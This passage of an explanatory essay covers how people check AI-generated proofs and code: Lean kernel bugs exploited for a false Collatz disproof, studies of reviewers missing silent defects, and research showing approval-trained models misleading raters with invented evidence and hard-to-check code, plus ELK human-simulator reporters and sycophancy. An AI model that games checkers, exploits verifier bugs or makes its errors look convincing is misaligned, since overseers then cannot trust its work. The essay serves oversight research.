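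OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so it would be a reader's mistake to treat a paper as certified just because it comes with Lean code. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were complete. Other results from the same release are much better formalized. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, and repaired 14 others.

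Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, say that many of OpenAI's pairs of papers and Lean proofs "diverge in subtle or significant ways". They say this in passing and give no count, but they are experts in formalisation. When the paper and the formal proof diverge, the theorem can be certain even though the written argument contains an error, and someone who studies the paper may be learning a proof that no machine has checked.

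In *The Footprint Moved*, a much smaller audit also on Artificial Wasteland, AI agents applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that the site's pages cite. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 sentences on the pages overstated what the files proved, and the agents flagged 20 more for later review. In most of those 20, the file proved something exact about a definition, but the page described the real thing that the definition was supposed to represent.

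The first question gets much harder when the definitions are new. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all of these groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Axiom's statement of the theorem takes a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines hold definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Reading the 5,600 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours, so the harder part may be finding people who know the groups well enough to check the definitions.

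Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out some errors. If a faulty definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true, only weaker, so the proof doesn't rule out that kind of error.

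### Building the proof and matching it to the statement

Compiling a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory compiling it. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

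Sutherland (2026) kept a public log of the checks on the Riemann proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company behind the proof, so it matters that other people repeated them. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day and obtained the same exported proof file.

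A file that compiles today may not compile later. When Artificial Wasteland tried its 26 files with the newest version of Lean, two no longer compiled, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions had specified a version. A utility that wants to recheck a certificate in five years should keep the exact software along with the proof.

Code can also compile without proving anything important. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so anyone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The real proof uses only the three standard axioms.

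A malicious author could, more subtly, change how Lean interprets the words of the theorem, so that a familiar statement means something else. For high-stakes cases, Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The reviewer writes the statement, called the challenge, in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it in a plain format, and checks it where the submission's code can no longer interfere. If the check succeeds, the proof establishes exactly the statement in the challenge, uses only axioms the reviewer allowed, and has passed the kernel. The tool's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists the guarantee's assumptions, including that the sandbox works and the kernel is correct.

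The communities wrote such a challenge for the Riemann hypothesis, using only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and a second, independent tool both showed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland had also confirmed that the copies of 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This ruled out the possibility that someone had altered a definition in those copies.

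Terence Tao and other mathematicians are trying to make this routine. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) introduces a registry where each entry has a short challenge file that people can read and a proof of any length. Comparator checks the proof against the challenge file, and a language model judges whether the plain-language description fits the formal statement. Registration therefore depends partly on an AI's judgment about something machines can't settle, and Tao stresses that the checks fall well short of peer review.

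### When the checker itself is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the official kernel, but both the kernel and nanoda, a separate checker, accepted it.

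de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. Lean lets users define new types, including types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested type, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If some part of the original definition did not appear in the data it described, that part vanished from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. An author could put something of the wrong type there, much like the proof about divisibility by 3 in the earlier example. That was enough to prove a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including the falsity of the Collatz conjecture. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example on 28 July, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

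Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug, and the disproof contained the kind of error that this version missed. The nanoda bug had been reported shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, sceptically compares a second checker to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that fails to start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Almost immediately afterwards, however, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of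 them.

A second checker therefore seems to protect well against accidents but less well against a determined search. Honest authors would hardly ever hit two unrelated bugs with the same proof, but a system that kept trying until both checkers accepted its proof might. An honest author would probably not have triggered even the first bug, because only code that passed a definition straight to the kernel, skipping the software that normally catches such errors, could reach it. So alignment still matters somewhat for a formal certificate, although much less than for an unchecked program. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to.

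Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with correctness proofs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche's proof shows that whatever it accepts can be read as true statements about mathematical sets. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof.

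The guarantee still rests on some assumptions. Set theory itself must be consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so an error in that kernel could in principle undermine the new checker. And a correct program can still go wrong if the compiler, the software that translates it into machine instructions, has a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Compiler bugs would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

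De Moura announced these tools on 15 October, five weeks before the Riemann release. At first the versions included with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the Riemann proof, because they did not support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof that evening after 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Nanoda had already accepted it in 28 minutes. In their statement the next day, the communities said that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, had checked the proof. They expressed "full confidence" that it was correct.

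Checking may become harder as proofs grow. The exported Riemann proof takes up more than 60 gigabytes. De Moura mentions another project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He says the current way of using separate checkers does not scale that far.

### Rebuilding an understanding of the proof

The certificate established that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians still wanted to know why, and they disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody can explain it. The first guides to the proof appeared almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. First, a new estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can drift in one direction. Standard analysis then shows that any zero to the right of the critical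 line would break that limit. Finally, a known symmetry of the function extends the result to the left side.

The guide also uses Lean to check part of this structure. It takes the estimate as an assumption, and Lean confirms that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. Readers therefore know that the difficulty lies in the estimate, and they can study the rest of the argument separately. The check does not show whether anyone can explain why the estimate holds.

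Another guide, *The Riemann Handbook*, by the GitHub user tamnd, rewrites the proof as ordinary mathematics. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map that colours each file by its field of mathematics. The software's field assignments matched a language model's only about half the time, and the page includes a warning not to treat some of its AI-written labels as a census.

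No kernel can check whether a guide explains a proof correctly. Even a clear guide can misdescribe the code, as the agent's two-page summary of the dosing program did. Readers can check a guide more easily if it links each step to the relevant lines of Lean, as the 14-component guide does.

The proof may also become simpler, and Alpöge expects others to shorten it massively. However, AI-written proofs aren't always a good starting point. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalising a result on sphere packing in eight dimensions when a company produced its own version with AI. The team found it easier to discard the AI's code and start again, with AI assistance, than to clean it up.

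OpenAI has tried to organise the work of understanding results before it announces them. On 26 October it announced three more, including the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to make sense of them. The shepherds recommended a different way of releasing each result. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that they had already begun this work when OpenAI announced the results. This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on the time of a few experts, and OpenAI's model had produced hundreds of results earlier the same month.

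### Why most outputs have no specification this exact

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to certify because mathematicians had studied the statement for 167 years and had agreed on what it said long before anyone proved it. The formal version took one line and relied on definitions that many people had already used in other proofs, which tends to expose mistakes in the definitions. By contrast, a company that orders a new program usually writes the specification in the same month as the code, and often has the same people or the same AI write both.

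For most software, nobody could write a complete specification even with more time. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean, so the developer could in principle have proved anything about it. The developer defined correct as passing two standard sets of tests, and proved only a few properties beyond that. A website should be easy to use, load quickly and show people what they expect, but there is no agreed formula for any of these. The con-leche checker is a rare exception because one sentence is enough to specify what it must never do.

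When a program controls physical equipment, a proof about the program doesn't cover the equipment. A proof about the dosing program concerns the numbers sent to the pump. It doesn't show that the pump delivers that amount, that the supplier filled the tank with the right chemical, or that 4 milligrams per litre is a safe limit for this town. In each case, a definition may not match the thing it stands for, as Artificial Wasteland found on its own pages.

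The engineer can still test a specification before relying on it, for example by inventing some obviously bad programs and checking whether the specification rules them out. A program that never adds chlorine reveals the missing minimum, and one that relies on a dead temperature sensor reveals the need for a rule about stale readings. This takes knowledge of water treatment rather than of formal proofs, and each gap gives the agent something more to prove. But the engineer won't think of every way a program can fail, and will have to look for the others in the code itself.

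## Reviewing AI work by hand

Where no proof covers a claim about the dosing program, the engineer has to look for faults personally. Experiments show that people who review AI work usually make an effort, but much of that effort goes into checks that could not have revealed the fault.

### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass hidden automatic checks before participants could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

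Each person received correct code in two tasks. In another two, the code had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect that passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for failures as for successes, so it was a poor guide to whether a solution was correct.

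Participants judged their own thoroughness somewhat more accurately. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the figures do not show that those who missed the defect would have caught it by reviewing for five more minutes. People who caught the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with about 43% for those who missed it), which may reflect time spent reading and thinking.

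More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people don't seem to become good reviewers just by delegating a lot. Success rates varied more by task than by skill, from 8% to 75%. This fits Gaube and colleagues' point that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability.

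A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. These groups were very small (12 and six people), and they did not all face the same tasks. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). It is therefore plausible, but far from established, that one success is enough to make reviewers relax.

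### Where the reviews went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got, which shows where the 43 failures happened:

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
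| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested any specific way the code might be wrong. Asking the agent to "check the code" counted as general checking because the participant did not say what to look for.

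After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence became no more accurate, even though they had just seen their own mistakes.

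### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence against it. Much of the early research on it used simulated cockpits in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

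In one experiment, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, those with the aid followed 65% of the wrong instructions and missed 41% of the unannounced events. Those without the aid missed 3% of the same events.

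These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid improved their overall performance from 84 correct responses per 100 events to 89, but they had largely stopped watching for the cases it missed.

Missing a silent defect is much like an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. Here the aid is the automatic checks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. This can happen within a single session, even without any long-term loss of skill.

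Professional pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots who described their decisions also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An engineer should therefore record each check and its result at the time, instead of reconstructing the review later from memory.

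Simply telling people to check does little. In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, errors did not fall when students worked in pairs, when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, or when training told them they must verify. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors, which most resemble missing a silent defect.

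Accountability may help if people feel it. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported benefits for people who saw themselves as accountable. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to impose accountability on pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Adding the engineer's signature to an approval form is therefore unlikely to help the utility much on its own.

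### When explanations help

The engineer could also ask the agent to explain the code. But in many experiments, explanations have made people agree with an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. In one task, judging whether beer reviews were positive, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence levels were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw which words had influenced the AI were right 88% of the time. Across the study, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

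The much more fluent explanations that language models can write don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income. Everyone saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, now an old model. A neutral explanation made people follow the prediction more often, but their accuracy did not change significantly. A further analysis suggested that this was because people's acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as their acceptance of right ones.

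Other results are more encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason. Participants tried to find the correct exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route as a highlighted line. Whenever the answer was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

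The line led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Following a line and looking for a crossed wall takes much less work than solving a large maze. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help in medium mazes, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when being right earned them more money.

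Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that AI explanations improved people's accuracy on one task but not on another. On puzzles about visual patterns, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, however, people who saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also corrected more of its errors, though still fewer than half (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people.

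The difference may arise because readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the question, but have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. That can't fully explain it, because Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on questions from the same test. The quality of the explanations may also matter. When Cohen and colleagues used expert-written explanations from that older study, people scored only 55.5%.

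The engineer should therefore ask for explanations that are easy to compare with the program. "The program handles sensor failures robustly" is too vague to check, but the engineer can check in a minute whether "Line 412 raises an alarm if the temperature reading is more than ten minutes old" is true. If line 412 does something else, the engineer knows the agent's explanation is wrong. Checkable explanations matter even more if training has made the agent good at persuading its reviewers.

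### A procedure for reviewing by hand

The ways in which participants missed silent defects suggest a better way to review:

1. Before looking at the output, write down what could be wrong with it.
2. For each possible fault, produce evidence that would look different if the fault were there.
3. Interpret that evidence yourself, using an answer you worked out beforehand.

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a point where reviews failed.

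In one task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total from a list of charges. Approved charges increase the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges leave it unchanged. The agent's code ignored refunds, treating them like cancelled charges.

The reviewer reads the written requirements before the code or the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Each requirement suggests possible faults. The function might leave out an approved charge, count a cancelled one, ignore a refund, add a refund instead of subtracting it, or put one member's charge on another's account.

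Next, the reviewer looks for inputs that would expose these faults. To find out whether the function ignores refunds, they need a case in which ignoring a refund changes the total:

| Charges for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test can reveal the defect. The reviewer could run a hundred tests like the first two and learn nothing about refunds. They could also find the defect by reading the code, but they might easily overlook it because every line that handles approved charges is correct.

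The reviewer should work out the correct total from the requirements and write it down before running the test. If they have written "$0" and the screen shows "$40", the mismatch is easy to see. Without a written answer, $40 may look reasonable because it is the amount of the charge. This may be how some participants overlooked evidence on their screens. After a repair, the reviewer should run all the tests again, since in four cases participants recognised the defect but did not fix it properly.

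Some participants let the agent write the tests. One ran the available tests and the compulsory checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." But an agent that writes both a test's input and its expected answer can repeat its own mistake. It might test an empty list, a cancelled charge and a very large charge, but never a refund. Or it might include the $40 refund but give $40 as the expected total, because it has misunderstood what a refund is. The faulty code would then pass a test that seems to confirm that refunds work.

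The same thing would happen if the agent had left the defect in deliberately. Either way, the reviewer can let the agent suggest inputs and run the tests, but should check which requirements the inputs cover and work out the expected answers independently.

The billing defect was the easiest of the six to catch. The others also had simple inputs that exposed them, but participants found these less often:

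| What the function does | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" in its last step | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Orders a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
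| Reports machines' status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | Two readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
| Lists who attended each class | Leaves people out of their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merges overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

A reviewer can turn these defects into questions for other programs. What happens when a value is exactly at a limit, when entries arrive in the wrong order, or when the same item appears twice? Does the program treat two different things as the same?

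For the dosing program, the engineer might list 20 possible faults before opening the code. A sensor might stop updating, readings might arrive out of order, the flow might fall to zero, or a power cut might erase the record of the last dose. To test how the program handles a dead temperature sensor, the engineer could first write down what should happen, such as an alarm within ten minutes. They could then simulate a day on which the water cools from 20 to 4 degrees while the program keeps receiving the same reading. The program would raise no alarm, which would expose the defect.

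At half an hour each, testing all 20 faults would take ten hours. Reading the 500 lines that handle sensors and pumps would take another two and a half, so the engineer could do both before Friday. Knowing how water plants fail helps here too, but the tests cover only the faults the engineer thought of.

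## Asking whether the system was trained to be right or to look right

Like the engineer, the people who judged the agent's work during training could test only for faults they thought of. If the developer rewarded the agent for programs that worked, the remaining faults are mostly ones it could not avoid, but if the reward was for programs that raters accepted, they are more likely to be ones that reviewers overlook.

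### How approval can rise without better answers

Suppose that a share c of an AI system's answers are correct, and that raters approve all of these but catch only a share d of the wrong ones. The share of answers they approve is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − d).

If 60% of the answers are correct and raters catch half of the errors, they approve 80%. Training could raise this figure by making more answers correct or by making errors harder to catch:

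| | Correct answers (c) | Errors that raters catch (d) | Approval | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| The system makes fewer errors | 70% | 50% | 85% | 18% |
| The system's errors look more convincing | 60% | 25% | 90% | 33% |

A developer who saw only the approval rates would choose the system in the last row, although it is right no more often than before.

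Training can reward accuracy more than persuasion. From the starting point, each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.5 points of approval, while each one-point drop in the catch rate adds only 0.4. What the system learns therefore depends on which change is easier to make. If it can get better at the task, it may well learn to be right. If the task is beyond its abilities, or it lacks the necessary information, accuracy hardly changes and approval can rise only if the catch rate falls. The gain from accuracy also shrinks as raters become easier to fool. Once they catch only 25% of errors, each extra point of correct answers adds only 0.25 points of approval.

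The formula leaves out a good deal, including that raters reject some correct answers. If they reject a share f of them, an extra percentage point of correct answers raises approval by only d − f points, or 0.05 points when the catch rate d is 25% and f is 20%. The formula also treats c and d as independent, although clear code may be both easier to get right and easier to check. And it assumes that raters approve or reject one answer at a time, when they often compare two.

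Many developers also reward programs for passing automatic tests. The same formula applies, with d as the share of wrong programs that fail the tests. The tests for the dosing program all supplied fresh temperature readings, so training that relied on them would have rewarded the version with the sensor defect as highly as a correct one.

### Why asking the system may not help

The agent may have information about its program that the engineer lacks, so the engineer could ask the agent whether anything is wrong with the program. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined how developers could train a system to answer such questions honestly. Latent knowledge here means information that a system uses internally but that does not show in what people can observe.

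Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must have worked out that the diamond will be gone, but nobody watching the video could tell.

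The developers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the system's conclusions into terms that people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

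If people label 1,000 cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. Another 100,000 correct labels would leave them tied, because the person's belief is true in every case. If people mislabel 20 of the 1,000 cases in a predictable way, the human simulator still scores 1,000 but the direct translator scores only 980, so training favours the simulator. The reporters would also give different answers about tampering that fools people, but people cannot label those cases correctly.

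At the water plant, the engineer might ask whether the program can handle a failed temperature sensor. If the agent has detected the defect, a direct translator would answer no. A human simulator would answer yes, because someone who had read the agent's summary and seen the tests pass would believe the program can.

Better labels help to some extent. For example, a person could plan the tampering and then label the case correctly even when other observers would be fooled. But a reporter trained on these labels could learn to imitate an exceptionally thorough observer, and it would still miss tampering that relies on something no person understands. Christiano and colleagues argue that AI assistance extends the range of cases people can label but does not, in the worst case, cover all the information the system has.

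The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A safe diamond and a stolen one behind a hacked camera can produce identical videos, so a human simulator would give the same answer about both, while a direct translator would give different answers. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by picking at random among the explanations that fit the video, without revealing the truth.

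In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most probable. An agent that reports water at 20 degrees because it has no reason to doubt a sensor that is wrong is honest but not truthful. They prove that training that depends only on behaviour, and does not favour any system over others that perform equally well, cannot guarantee an honest system even if all the feedback is correct. If the feedback contains mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible in training imitates the evaluator.

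The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but training could still produce an honest system, since real training may favour whichever reporter is simpler or easier to learn, and that could be the honest one. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine the system's internals and not just its behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it during use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might work, but people would have no labels to confirm that the model had extended the pattern correctly beyond the best evaluator it was trained with.

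### An experiment on misleading reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval training makes errors harder to catch by comparing small language models before and after such training. In a reading task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle.

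The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human raters. For the reading task, the team tried one reward model that predicted people's judgements on that task and another that predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, code earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

People then judged answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question, and the 10 computing students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

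| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading (with the task-specific reward model) and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models became hardly any more accurate. Reviewers put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

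The trained reading model defended wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more convincing, and it contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the reviewer accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%.

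### What was wrong with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models were never given the story, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

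In the approval formula, c could hardly rise above guessing, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. Chandna and colleagues fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward rose too.

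In a further run, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text did stop the model from learning to be right. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although their summary says it is. They also did not repeat the human part of the experiment. The repaired model is right 72% of the time, but it could still be unusually convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has measured this.

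Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to represent raters who do not have time to check a long text, and they pointed out that training software often cuts text short. They still consider the result unintended because they neither told the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception.

The point about hurried raters is reasonable, but it does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer the question. The paper had also called the method standard without mentioning either restriction, so its reading results are a poor estimate of how much ordinary approval training misleads people.

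The programming result has held up better, although nobody has repeated the experiment with its problems fixed. About 35% of the task descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. Still, the increase in approval is about what the formula would predict if it came mainly from errors that reviewers missed. Chandna and colleagues found that the model was right about 35% of the time before approval training. With 65% of programs wrong, an 18.3-point rise in the false approval rate would raise overall approval by about 12 points, and the measured increase was 14.3 points.

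Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained for approval. This result and the repaired reading task suggest that models can learn to be right when they have the information they need and the reward depends on correctness. An engineer should be most suspicious of convincing work on tasks where either condition was probably not met.

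### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Newer models show related problems outside such experiments. Sycophancy means tending to shift answers towards the user's opinion, whether or not it is correct. Human ratings can encourage it because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, but every model gave more considerations in favour of what a person was already inclined to do than against it.

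A sycophantic answer can consist entirely of true statements. If the engineer is inclined to approve the dosing program, the agent could list all five of the program's strengths but only one of its five weaknesses. Checking each statement would not reveal the four missing weaknesses.

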